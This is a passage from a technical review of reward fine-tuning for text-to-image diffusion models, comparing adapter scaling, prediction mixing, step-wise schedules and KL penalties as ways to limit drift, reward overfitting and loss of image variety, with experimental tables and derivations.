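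Manujith and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with Diffusion-DPO, which trains directly on people's choices between pairs of images, without a separate reward model. They trained six versions, with β from 500 to 10,000, at about 336 GPU-hours each. They used mixing to make each version imitate the other five, and compared average scores on 500 prompts. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average score.

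| Score | Error for λ ≤ 1 (%) | Error for λ > 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.15 | 2.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.26 | 1.39 |
| CLIP (match with the prompt) | 0.43 | 1.34 |

The small errors for λ ≤ 1 are weak evidence that mixing works, because the retrained models' scores barely differ. Between β = 1,000 and β = 10,000, PickScore ranges only from 0.2308 to 0.2314. When Manujith and colleagues used the β = 2,000 model to imitate those at 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000, the mixture missed their PickScores by about 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.0003. The β = 2,000 model without mixing would have missed by 0.0002, 0.0001 and 0.0005.

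The models trained with the weakest penalties make a better test, because they had visibly exploited the training signal. The β = 500 model's PickScore had dropped to 0.2273. Manujith and colleagues mixed three such models with the base model to imitate the β = 2,000 model, which they considered healthy. They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the image features of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike.

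| Starting model | λ | FID to the β = 2,000 model before mixing | FID after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 0.125 | 73.0 | 50.7 |
| β = 500 | 0.25 | 61.6 | 47.1 |
| β = 750 | 0.375 | 50.0 | 48.4 |

Mixing clearly moved the two worst models toward the healthy one, but it is harder to tell how close they came. At λ = 0.125 the sampler relies mostly on the base model, and the table has no figure for the base model alone. It also lacks the distance between two batches from the healthy model, which would be above zero with only 1,000 prompts. All three mixtures ended between 47 and 51, which might be close to the distance between two healthy batches or might be the distance from the healthy model to the base model. Manujith and colleagues note that a mixture can match a retrained model's scores while producing visibly different images.

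These experiments compare prediction mixing with retrained models or with the tuned model at full strength, not with a scaled adapter. (Cheng and colleagues did compare mixing with weight averaging, but for models tuned on different rewards, which is a separate problem.) The experiments support the claim that mixing can replace some retraining, but they can't show that it is better than scaling the adapter, which takes less compute.

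### Extrapolating past the tuned model

The averaging formula also accepts values of λ above 1, which make the base model's weight negative and move the sampler past the tuned model's prediction, away from the base model's. In theory, this lowers the KL coefficient below its training value. This is the wrong direction for restoring variety, but it is the main use that Jin and colleagues demonstrate. They tested it on public models trained by several methods, with 20 denoising steps.

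One test used a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Liu and colleagues had tuned to write legible text in images. The table gives the text accuracy and the score from an aesthetic predictor that was not used in training.

| λ | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.838 | 5.25 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
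| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

The tradeoff is mildly favourable below λ = 1. At λ = 0.4, the mixture keeps 71% of the accuracy gain with 60% of the aesthetic loss. The tradeoff gets much worse above λ = 1. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 2.8 raises accuracy by 0.044 but lowers the aesthetic score by 0.20, as much as all of training did.

On GenEval, extrapolation raised the tuned model's score from 93.2% to 94.4% at λ = 1.4. GenEval checks the contents of the picture, so this is a real gain, and it required no extra training. The results on human-preference rewards are harder to interpret. For the model tuned on PickScore, the average PickScore rose from 23.29 at λ = 1 to 23.58 at λ = 2.2, and the aesthetic score rose from 6.45 to 6.64, but ImageReward, a held-out reward, went from 1.40 to 1.39. Jin and colleagues also report that images at λ = 1.4 beat the tuned model's 75% of the time, but they used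 PickScore itself to choose the winners. They didn't measure the variety of images from different seeds.

Extrapolation broke down in another of their tests, which used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned with a reward for images that are hard to compress. Its image files were 1.35 times the size of the base model's. The ratio rose to 1.43 at λ = 1.6 but fell back to 1.37 at λ = 3. Raising λ could never lower the average reward if the tuned model were the regularized optimum for this reward and the sampler drew from the exact mixture, so at least one of those assumptions had failed by λ = 3.

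DeRaDiff had a similar problem. Mixtures that started from the β = 2,000 model scored lower than the retrained models. At λ = 2 the PickScore was 0.2296, compared with 0.2314 for the model retrained at β = 1,000, and at λ = 4 it was 0.2243, compared with 0.2273 at β = 500. Sample images at high λ also had the artefacts of reward hacking. Manujith and colleagues suggest that the mixed variance may stop being valid when λ exceeds 1. But the two variances are equal in their own derivation, which makes the mixed variance the same for every λ, so it can't become invalid. The more likely cause is the mean, which moves beyond anything that either network learned to predict.

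Cheng and colleagues had better results up to λ = 2. In some of their examples, stronger mixing corrected an object's colour where the retrained model had got it wrong. Their starting model had a working KL penalty and a narrow task, which probably left more room for extrapolation.

### The cost of running two models

Prediction mixing roughly doubles the time it takes to generate an image. Cheng and colleagues measured 11.11 seconds per image when they mixed two tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 5.46 seconds for one model. With classifier-free guidance, each model runs twice per step, so mixing takes four network calls. Memory is less of a problem with LoRA, because both models share the frozen base weights and the sampler can switch the adapter on and off.

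For an engineer looking for a good setting, mixing predictions takes little compute compared with a 336-GPU-hour training run. But a service that generates millions of images would need the extra compute for every image, whereas a scaled adapter merged into the weights adds none.

Cheng and colleagues found a way to avoid the extra computation when mixing several tuned models. At each step, the sampler picks one model at random, with probabilities equal to the mixing weights, and runs only that one. They proved that this gives the same distribution of noisy images as averaging the predictions, for a sampler that adds fresh noise and takes infinitely many small steps. With a realistic number of steps, generation took 5.64 seconds per image and the rewards were close to those from full averaging. They ruled the method out for adjusting the KL coefficient because some weights can be negative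 and so can't serve as probabilities, but weights are negative only when λ is above 1. To move back toward the base model, a sampler could switch the adapter on at each step with probability λ, and the proof would still apply, although they didn't test this use.

### Changing the mixture from step to step

All the methods above use the same λ throughout denoising. Jena and colleagues argue that this is a mistake for images, both in adapter scaling and in the KL penalty. The early steps determine which of many possible pictures will emerge, and the late steps fill in detail. A user who wants varied pictures with high-reward details should therefore keep the sampler close to the base model early and loosen that constraint later.

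Their method, Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), replaces the fixed weight with a schedule:

score_AIG = γ(t)·score_base + (1 − γ(t))·score_tuned

The base model's weight γ(t) is 1 at the start of generation, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. In the notation used so far, λ rises from 0 to 1. The name comes from annealed importance sampling, a statistical method that moves gradually from an easily sampled distribution to the target distribution through geometric mixtures of the two.

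The base model's weight also falls to zero because the reward may favour a style that the base model rarely produces, and a constant pull toward the base model would keep blurring that style until the end. Jena and colleagues call this problem reference mismatch.

They motivate the schedule with a toy example in which the data are a finite set of images μ₁, μ₂, … with probabilities w₁, w₂, …. Adding noise turns each image into a Gaussian cloud, so the noisy distribution is a weighted sum of clouds. At high noise the clouds overlap almost completely. As the noise falls they separate, and a sample inside one cloud can no longer easily move to another.

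In a simple example, the only two "images" are the points −1 and +1 on a line. The base model gives each a probability of 50%, while the tuned model gives 1% to −1 and 99% to +1.

- With noise of standard deviation 3, a sample at −1 is only about 1.25 times as likely to come from the left image as from the right one, judging by its position alone. The tuned model's 99-to-1 preference overwhelms this evidence and pushes the sample to the right.
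- With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the position favours the left image by more than a billion to one. The preference no longer matters, and both models move the sample to the left.

If tuning only changed how often each image appears, the two models would differ early in sampling and agree late. AIG follows the base model early, so it would undo most of that tuning. It keeps the tuned model's changes to the images themselves, such as a different style or sharper detail. This is sensible when the lost variety is the problem, but it doesn't approximate a larger KL coefficient, because the KL-regularized optimum differs from the base model only in how often each image appears.

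Jena and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that follows from the same point. AIG assumes that every kind of picture the base model might start has a high-reward version nearby. This is usually true for changes of style, but it may be false when the reward depends on the number or position of objects, because the early steps fix the layout and the tuned model takes over too late to correct it. Jena and colleagues report a large improvement in quality but no significant improvement in how well images match their prompts. A model tuned on GenEval would probably lose much of its gain under this schedule.

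Jena and colleagues tested the method with 36 participants, who cast more than 1,500 votes. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each tuned with DRaFT on either PickScore or HPSv2. For each of 40 prompts, the researchers generated 50 images per method from the same initial noise, and participants saw a random nine from each method side by side. They preferred AIG to DRaFT for diversity and quality, and rated it no worse at matching the prompt. The pattern held for all four combinations of model and reward, and changed little when each participant's votes counted equally.

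The DRaFT models in the study ran at full adapter strength. These were models with no penalty on drift and obvious loss of variety, so almost any step back toward the base model would have had a good chance of winning on diversity. The votes show that AIG is better than doing nothing, but they are no evidence that it is better than a scaled adapter. (Jena and colleagues do compare the two with automatic measures.)

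Clark and colleagues had already tried something close to a step-by-step schedule. In some runs they switched the DRaFT adapter on partway through denoising, which had little effect when only the last few steps remained. In others they switched it off before the end. Together, the tests indicate that the early steps matter too. This is consistent with AIG, whose gradual schedule gives the tuned model some influence well before the end. But the schedule has to shift toward the tuned model early enough, and relying on the base model in the early steps loses part of what the tuned model learned. A user of AIG has to choose a whole curve rather than a single number, and the right curve probably depends on the reward.

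An abrupt switch also takes less compute than AIG. When λ is 0 or 1 at every step, the sampler runs only one network per step, so it takes no longer than the tuned model alone. An engineer could get a gradual schedule with almost as little compute by raising the adapter scale from 0 to 1 during generation. This would scale the adapter's weights at each step instead of averaging two predictions, and it would require keeping the adapter separate from the base weights.

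## The case for limiting drift during training, and the direct comparisons

Adapter scaling and prediction mixing are both applied after fine-tuning is finished. Researchers who favour a constraint during training argue that this may be too late, because unconstrained training can produce a model that reaches the same reward as a constrained one but has changed in many other ways. Shrinking the weight change afterward then undoes the useful changes along with the harmful ones.

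### What a penalty can do during training

The usual constraint is a KL penalty, which penalizes differences between the tuned and base models' predictions. The penalty depends on how much the predictions change, not on the size of the weight change, so even a large weight change incurs no penalty if the predictions stay the same. Adapter scaling multiplies the whole weight change by one number, regardless of how each part affects the predictions.

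The penalty also affects which solution training finds. Many weight changes can produce about the same reward, and the penalty favours those that leave the base model's images otherwise unchanged. This is exact at the KL-regularized optimum, where each image's probability is its base-model probability multiplied by exp(r(x)/β) and divided by a constant Z.

At the optimum, two images with equal reward keep the probability ratio they had in the base model. If the base model draws sandwiches on a wooden table three times as often as on a pale background, and the judge scores both alike, the ratio stays three to one. Images with lower rewards become rarer, but only up to a limit. Z can't exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward, so an image whose reward is g below the maximum keeps at least a fraction exp(−g/β) of its base-model probability. With g = 1 and β = 0.5, that fraction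 is 14%.

Training without a penalty gives no such guarantee, and scaling the adapter down afterward can't target only the harmful changes. Suppose a model learned to arrange objects correctly but also to paint every background pale, and both effects shrink in proportion to the adapter scale λ. Removing nine tenths of the background effect requires λ = 0.1, which also removes nine tenths of the improvement in arrangement. Real effects may not be proportional to λ, and scaling works well if the harmful ones fade first, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

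Another reason to limit drift during training is that these models train on their own images. Kim, Simon and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefMix* that this can lock in a loss of variety. If a type of image has probability p, a group of N images contains at least one example with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. For a group of 24, this probability is 92% when p is 10%, 21% when p is 1%, and 2.4% when p is 0.1%. A type missing from the group gets no direct training signal, so it can keep getting rarer even if its reward is high.

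RefMix changes the training images instead of adding a penalty. For three quarters of them, the base model runs about the first 10% of the denoising steps and the current model runs the rest. Kim and colleagues also tried mixing in images the base model had generated in advance, but this lowered the reward because those images fell further behind as the current model improved.

They then tested whether the change had to happen during training. They compared a model trained with RefMix to one trained without it by a recent method called NFT, using the base model for the early generation steps in both cases. At the same reward, the RefMix model's images were up to 44% more diverse. This is good evidence that intervening during training can preserve variety that a similar intervention at generation time does not recover. But the generation-time intervention switched models partway through denoising,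 which is closer to AIG than to adapter scaling, and RefMix is not a KL penalty.

### Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues released two Flow-GRPO adapters tuned on GenEval, one trained with a KL penalty and one without. Zhang and Liu compared them on 553 prompts that were in neither adapter's training set, with 32 images per prompt. They counted an image as correct only if it had exactly the requested number of each object, in the right colours and positions. By this measure, 51% of the base model's images were correct, compared with 91% for the penalized model and 92% for the unpenalized model.

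The two tuned models differ much more on individual prompts than these averages suggest. Their success rates were more than 0.1 apart on 117 prompts, and the unpenalized model did better on 62 of these and the penalized model on 55. The unpenalized model scored more than 0.1 below the base model on ten prompts, while the penalized model did so on only one. The table gives the number of correct images out of 32 for some of the largest differences.

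| Prompt | Base model | Trained with the penalty | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |

A change of 0.1 is only three or four images, so chance may explain some of the smaller drops, though it can't plausibly explain the first three rows. However, the comparison uses only one training run of each kind, and another pair of runs might fail on different prompts.

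The first three prompts are the best evidence that an unconstrained run can do damage that would be hard to repair by scaling. Scaling down the unpenalized adapter gives models between the base model and the full unpenalized model, shown in the second and last columns. If the success rate changes steadily between them, the number of correct white sandwiches stays between 1 and 9, compared with 27 for the penalized model. An intermediate model could beat both ends, as Wortsman and colleagues found for image classifiers. But to match the penalized model, it would have to beat them by a wide margin on many prompts at once, because the penalized model improved on the base model for nine of the ten prompts that regressed without the penalty.

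The last two rows show that the penalty also preserves some of the base model's failures. The base model draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which GenEval's object detector classifies as a teddy bear. The penalized model kept drawing toys, while the unpenalized model switched to an animal and its images passed the judge every time. For "a brown orange", the unpenalized model learned to draw a dried slice. Whether these changes are improvements depends on what the user meant, since a purple toy bear is a reasonable answer to the first prompt.

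The penalty did not prevent the loss of variety either. Zhang and Liu measured the average distance between the image features of eight pictures from the same prompt. It fell from 0.36 in the base model to 0.24 in the penalized one. When they counted only correct pictures, it fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so removing mistakes explains little of the drop. In their examples from three prompts about the relative position of two objects, the penalized model repeats nearly the same layout on a plain background for every seed. The unpenalized model collapsed further, with a pale background in every image. But the penalized model is clearly not the theoretical optimum for a reward that ignores backgrounds. Training may have stopped short of the optimum, or plain backgrounds may earn reward by making objects easier to detect.

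The obvious next test is to scale down the unpenalized adapter and see whether the background and the ten lost prompts recover before the rest of the gain disappears. Zhang and Liu report scaling only for the penalized adapter. Clark and colleagues and Jena and colleagues scaled adapters they had trained without a KL term, but these were DRaFT adapters for older models. Both Flow-GRPO adapters are public, so this test would require only generating and scoring images.

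### The cost of staying close

Penalized training often reaches a lower reward for the same compute. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps with and without a penalty. It used HPSv3, a newer human-preference model, as a held-out reward and measured diversity from the distances between image features.

| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
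|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The penalized model got 58% of the unpenalized model's GenEval gain while losing almost no diversity, and its HPSv3 score was higher than the base model's. This would be hard to match with adapter scaling. If scaling down the unpenalized adapter reduced reward and restored diversity in equal proportion, the scaled model would have a diversity of about 18.4 at the same GenEval score.

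The penalized Flow-GRPO adapter shows a different pattern, with almost the full GenEval gain and a large loss of variety. Most likely, a penalty slows both the gain and the loss, and He and colleagues measured their model at an earlier point. The penalty coefficients aren't directly comparable, though, because He and colleagues didn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, as is usual, in the two runs with β = 0 and β = 0.01. Without that division, a given β is relatively stronger if rewards within a group are close together.

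In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained models to draw between one and nine objects. The base model's counting accuracy was 28%. After 2,000 steps, accuracy was 77% without a penalty for differing from the fixed base model, 56% with the penalty at β = 0.01, and 41% at β = 0.04. On prompts for ten objects, which training didn't include, the unpenalized model scored 28%, the model with β = 0.01 scored 27%, and the model with β = 0.04 scored 9%. He and colleagues argue that as the model improves, the penalty grows until it dominates the loss, and progress stalls.

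The reference mismatch that Jena and colleagues describe is a related objection, since the base model may rarely produce the style that people prefer. Suppose the base model produces one style 1,000 times less often than another. If both styles have equal rewards, the rare style remains 1,000 times rarer at the regularized optimum. It becomes as common as the other only if its reward is higher by β·ln(1,000), or about 6.9β.

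Reference mismatch is also a problem for adapter scaling, because scaling down an adapter weakens everything it learned relative to the base model, including a style that people want. The objection is therefore a reason to prefer AIG, but not a reason to choose scaling over a KL penalty.

Other researchers have tried to fix the penalty itself. GARDO makes three changes:

- It penalizes only the images whose reward looks suspicious, about 10% of the total. These are images that rank much higher on the training reward than on two other reward models.
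- It periodically replaces the base model in the penalty with a copy of the current model.
- It gives extra weight to good images that are unlike the others in their group.

The first two changes brought the GenEval score back to 0.95, but diversity and HPSv3 remained below the base model's. The third change produced the high diversity in the last row of the table. Much of GARDO's best result therefore comes from rewarding diversity directly, which neither a standard KL penalty nor adapter scaling does.

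Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, are warier of replacing the reference because each replacement permits a little more drift, and the total can become large enough to encourage reward hacking. Their method uses a moving reference to learn from the reward but adds a KL penalty tied permanently to the base model. The penalty compares the tuned model with the base model's predictions under classifier-free guidance, because people normally use the base model with guidance. Its strength changes with the reward to allow fast learning early and limit reward hacking later. They report less reward hacking on held-out preference scores after training on GenEval and on text rendering.

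These designs weaken the claim that a KL penalty must greatly reduce reward. They also add settings that an engineer has to choose before training, an inconvenience that adapter scaling avoids.

### DRaFT's test with a held-out reward

Clark and colleagues compared scaling directly with two alternatives. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 steps and used PickScore as the held-out reward. If a method limits overfitting to HPSv2, its models should have a higher PickScore at a given HPSv2 score. They obtained a range of models in three ways:

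- For adapter scaling, they multiplied the final adapter by various numbers below one.
- For early stopping, they evaluated checkpoints from different points in the run.
- For the KL penalty, they trained several separate models with different coefficients.

They found scaling the most effective of the three, but they plot the comparison without giving numbers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

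Stopping training early worked less well than scaling. If scaling only undid the last part of training, an earlier checkpoint should have done just as well. The straight line between the base and tuned models therefore seems to contain better models than the path that training followed.

The result for the KL penalty is weaker evidence, because Clark and colleagues computed the penalty only at the last denoising step, when the image is almost finished and its composition is fixed. The same adapter acts at every step, so restraining it at the last one may also restrain it earlier, but the penalty doesn't measure drift in the early steps. Flow-GRPO's penalty compares predictions throughout denoising. The DRaFT experiment therefore shows only that scaling beat a penalty computed at the last step.

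Weight decay also constrained the scaled adapters somewhat during training. Clark and colleagues say it helped slightly but wasn't critical, so this probably matters less than the narrow penalty.

PickScore and HPSv2 started from the same CLIP model and may share some flaws. But when Clark and colleagues trained on PickScore, HPSv2 rose only from 0.270 to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Most of what a model learns from training on one doesn't raise its score on the other, so a method that keeps PickScore high is probably preserving something useful. Shared flaws could still favour one method over another, but which one is unknown. The comparison also doesn't measure variety, because PickScore rates images one at a time.

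### Reward–diversity frontiers on two base models

Jena and colleagues measured variety directly. They compared adapter scaling, a KL penalty and AIG, each at a range of settings, on the four combinations of model and reward in their user study (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each tuned on PickScore and on HPSv2). They generated more than 149,600 images per combination.

They plotted reward against diversity for every setting. The result is a reward–diversity frontier for each method, meaning the best reward that the method reaches at each level of diversity. To measure diversity, they compared each model's images for the 40 user-study prompts with the base model's images from the same seeds. The three main measures use features from Inception, an image-recognition network:

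- FID compares both the average features and the spread around them.
- Recall estimates how much of the base model's range the tuned model still covers. It draws a sphere around each tuned image, reaching to its tenth-nearest neighbour, and counts the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere.
- Spectral distance compares only the spread. It takes the eigenvalues of each model's feature covariance matrix, which are the variances along its main directions, and adds up the squared differences.

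Jena and colleagues introduced spectral distance because of reference mismatch, in which FID and recall can make a model look less diverse when only its style has changed. To see the problem with a single feature, suppose that feature has mean 0 and variance 1 across the base model's images.

| Tuned model | Mean | Variance | FID | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New style, same variety | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
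| Similar style, little variety | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.81 |

FID is much better for the model that has lost most of its variety, while spectral distance gives the opposite order. Spectral distance can also miss differences, since two models can have equal spread but generate entirely different images. If Jena and colleagues pooled the images from all 40 prompts before computing these measures, differences between prompts would also count as spread and could hide a collapse within each prompt.

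AIG had the best frontier in all four combinations, although its lead was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. Scaling tended to beat the KL penalty for models trained on PickScore, but the reverse seemed true for those trained on HPSv2. Among the PickScore models, scaling was competitive on FID but had low recall and a larger spectral distance, especially for SDXL. The scaled models therefore stayed fairly close to the base model overall but covered less of its range. As with DRaFT, the frontiers are plots without numbers.

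Jena and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well the images matched their prompts. Full-strength tuning lowered this score below the base model's. At equal diversity, AIG generally had better CLIP scores than scaling, except on prompts asking for photographs. They attribute the exception to reward tuning's cartoonish style, which AIG keeps more of than scaling does.

That exception points to a weakness in the main comparison. Each frontier plots the same reward used in training, so a method gets credit for preserving flaws that the reward doesn't penalize. AIG relies on the tuned model in the late steps, so if reward hacking takes the form of oversaturated texture, AIG will keep that texture and score well. The user study suggests that AIG's advantage doesn't come entirely from reward hacking, but the study didn't include a scaled adapter.

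Jena and colleagues also used a restricted version of the KL penalty. They summed the penalty over all denoising steps but passed its gradient only through the last step, as they did for the reward. The earlier terms added to the loss without changing the weights, so the penalty directly constrained only the last step.

The penalized runs also show signs of not having trained properly. SDXL produced good images at β = 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at β = 0.1. Jena and colleagues cite this as a practical drawback, since a coefficient that works for one model can fail for another. But a very strong KL penalty should keep a model close to its base, and base Stable Diffusion 1.4 works normally. The breakdown suggests unstable optimization, which a lower learning rate or a different implementation might have fixed. It also left fewer usable points on the KL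 penalty's frontier for that model.

The two studies disagree on the one case they share, which is using DRaFT to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2. Clark and colleagues found that scaling beat the KL penalty, while Jena and colleagues found signs of the reverse. This may be because the first study measured a held-out reward and the second measured diversity. Scaling could be better at keeping improvements that also raise a held-out reward, but worse at recovering lost diversity. The studies also differed in their prompts, number of denoising steps and implementation of the penalty, and neither reports repeated runs that would show how much the ranking of the two methods varies by chance.

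Scaling has done better than the KL penalty on PickScore, both when PickScore was the training reward and when it was held out, and it takes far fewer resources to tune. Neither study tested a penalty that works throughout denoising, so the evidence does not show that scaling beats one.

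## How distance in weights relates to divergence in images

The adapter scale sets how far the weights are from the base model's. At λ = 0.5, they are half as far away as the tuned model's weights. A KL penalty instead limits the divergence between the tuned and base models' images. For small weight changes, a fixed rule connects the two distances, so choosing a scale amounts to choosing a KL divergence. The rule can fail for larger changes, and researchers have measured little of this relationship in image generators.

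### The λ² law for small changes

A network's prediction is a smooth function of its weights, so a small enough weight change shifts the prediction in proportion:

ε̂_λ(x_t) ≈ ε̂_base(x_t) + λ·d(x_t)

Here d(x_t) is the derivative of the prediction in the direction of the learned weight change. It depends on the noisy image, the noise level and the prompt, but not on λ.

When each denoising step adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ_t, the KL divergence at that step is the squared distance between the two models' means, divided by 2σ_t². The mean moves in proportion to the prediction, so

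KL at step t ≈ λ²·c_t·‖d(x_t)‖²

where c_t depends only on the sampler's settings. Adding up the steps gives λ² times a constant. Halving a small weight change therefore leaves a quarter of the sum, and cutting it to a tenth leaves 1%. (The scaled model also passes through slightly different noisy images, but this only affects terms in λ³ and higher.)

Fan and colleagues proved that the sum is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the two models' finished images. The probability of a whole denoising path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and both models start from the same distribution of noise, so the sum, averaged over the scaled model's paths, equals the KL divergence between the two models' paths. A finished image is only the last point on a path, and discarding the other points cannot increase the divergence.

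The bound can be loose. Suppose an image is a single number, generated in two steps that each add noise with variance 1. The base model never shifts the number, while the tuned model adds 1 in the first step and subtracts 1 in the second. Each step contributes 0.5 to the bound, for a total of 1, but the divergence between the finished numbers is zero because the shifts cancel and both models produce the same distribution.

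For small changes, the divergence between finished images is normally also proportional to λ², with a constant that is no larger. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows more generally that when log probabilities change only slightly, the KL divergence is about half the variance of those changes. Doubling every change quadruples the variance, and so roughly quadruples the divergence.

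The factor c_t determines how much the difference at each step counts. Zhang and Liu describe Flow-GRPO's sampler as using σ_t = 0.7·√(t/(1−t)). With equal time steps, this makes the factor for velocity predictions proportional to (1−t)/t. The same difference in velocity then counts 81 times as much at t = 0.1, when the picture is almost finished, as at t = 0.9, when it is mostly noise. Differences in fine detail can therefore dominate the sum, even though the early steps settle the composition. Jena and colleagues leave this factor out of their penalty, so all steps count equally.

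Summing the per-step divergences is not useful for a deterministic sampler, because σ_t is zero and any difference in the predictions makes that step's divergence infinite. The divergence between finished images can still be finite because the initial noise is random.

The same expansion can be used to compare adapter scaling with prediction mixing. To second order, the scaled model predicts ε̂_base + λ·d + λ²·q, where q measures the curvature of the network's response. Mixing the base and tuned predictions gives ε̂_base + λ·(d + q). The two agree to first order in the weight change and differ by λ(1−λ)·q, which is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and largest at λ = 0.5, where it equals q/4.

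### One-dimensional examples

Suppose the base model generates numbers from N(0, 1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the tuned model generates them from N(2, 1). If the mean is linear in the weights, the model at scale λ generates from N(2λ, 1), and its KL divergence from the base model is (2λ)²/2 = 2λ². If the reward is the number itself, the average reward is 2λ. At λ = 0.5, the model keeps half the reward gain (1 out of 2) but only a quarter of the divergence (0.5 out of 2).

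Scaling is as good as retraining in this case. For this reward, the KL-regularized optimum with coefficient β is N(1/β, 1), so the tuned model is the optimum at β = 0.5 and the half-scale model is the optimum at β = 1.

But reward tuning rarely just moves the centre of a distribution. It may also narrow the distribution or make one type of image rare. The table shows the divergence at each scale, as a percentage of its value at full scale, for three cases. In the third column, the standard deviation falls linearly from 1 to 0.1 while the mean stays at 0. The last column uses the earlier geometric mixture example, in which one of two equally common types of image falls to 1%.

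| λ | Centre moves (%) | Spread shrinks (%) | One type becomes rare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 37 | 87 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the spread of images shrinks, most of the divergence builds up near full scale, so reducing λ from 1 to 0.75 removes 63% of it, compared with 44% under the λ² law. When one type of image becomes rare, the divergence levels off near full scale, so the same reduction removes only 13%.

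In all three columns, divergence is proportional to λ² near λ = 0, but at half scale it ranges from 14% to 61% of its full-scale value. A real adapter probably combines all three effects, in proportions that vary by prompt.

### Why larger changes break the rule

An adapter usually changes many layers at once, and the effects of stacked layers multiply. Suppose two layers each multiply their input by 1, and fine-tuning doubles both gains. An input of 1 then produces 4 instead of 1, a change of 3. At half scale, each gain is 1.5 and the output is 2.25, a change of 1.25. Prediction mixing averages the outputs of the two models, so it gives a change of 1.5, exactly half the full change. If the output is the mean of a Gaussian with a fixed spread, the half-scale model has 17% of the full divergence, compared with 25% for prediction mixing.

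The departure from proportionality is smaller when each layer changes less. If ten stacked layers each raise their gain by 5%, the output rises by 63% at full scale and 28% at half scale, so half the adapter produces about 45% of the effect. The size of the departure depends on how much fine-tuning changed the layers and on how their effects combine, and neither can be inferred from λ.

Changes in different layers can also cancel. Suppose two successive layers each have a gain of 1, and fine-tuning doubles the first gain and halves the second. For an input of 1, the output is 1 both before and after, so the function is the same even though the weights have moved. Halfway between the base and fine-tuned weights, the gains are 1.5 and 0.75, and the output is 1.125. The divergence from the base model is zero at both ends of the line and positive between them.

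The two settings of the gains give the same function. Gains of 10 and 0.1 would also give this function, despite being much farther away in weights. Real networks have many such symmetries. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Two models can therefore be far apart in weights and still produce identical images. In LoRA, doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged, so the separate sizes of A and B are a poor measure of what an adapter does.

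Two weight changes of the same size can also have very different effects. Consider a layer that multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the first input is typically around 10 and the second around 0.1, adding 0.1 to the first weight shifts the output by about 1, while adding 0.1 to the second shifts it by about 0.01. Under the λ² law, the first change produces about 10,000 times as much divergence as the second.

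The general formula for small changes is

KL ≈ ½·λ²·ΔᵀFΔ

where Δ is the learned weight change. F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to each direction in the weights. The penalty lemma uses a similar expression, but with a matrix that measures the effect on reward instead of on the distribution of images.

Δ is fixed when scaling a single adapter, so sensitivity affects only the constant in front of λ². Sensitivity matters more when an engineer reuses a scale on another adapter. A scale of 0.75 always removes a quarter of the weight change, but the remaining divergence could be large for one adapter and negligible for another, even if their weight changes have the same norm.

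### How denoising steps amplify small differences

Each denoising step starts from the previous step's output, so small differences can accumulate. Suppose the adapter shifts the image by one unit at each of 50 steps. If later steps leave earlier shifts unchanged, the final shift is 50 units. If each step also enlarges the accumulated shift by 10%, the final shift is about 1,164 units, and if each step shrinks it by 10%, about 10. Each total is still proportional to the shift per step, so compounding alone does not violate the λ² law, but it makes the constant hard to guess from the weights.

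Proportionality fails for individual images when denoising could produce either of two pictures. Suppose the seed is a number drawn from N(0, 1), and the model draws a cat when the seed is below some threshold and a dog otherwise. If tuning moves the threshold steadily from 0 to −2.33, cats fall from 50% of images to 1%. At λ = 0.5 they make up about 12%. The distribution changes smoothly, but the image from a seed of −1 switches abruptly from a cat to a dog at λ ≈ 0.43.

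KL divergence and image-by-image comparisons can therefore give different impressions of the same path. The image sequences that Clark and colleagues published show that some seeds change smoothly, but other seeds could still switch abruptly.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies a parallel case, in which the diffusion model's weights stay fixed and the starting noise is adjusted to raise an image's reward. The paper shows that tiny changes to the noise can produce markedly different images from the same prompt, and proves that keeping the noise close to its starting point does not guarantee that the resulting image distributions stay close.

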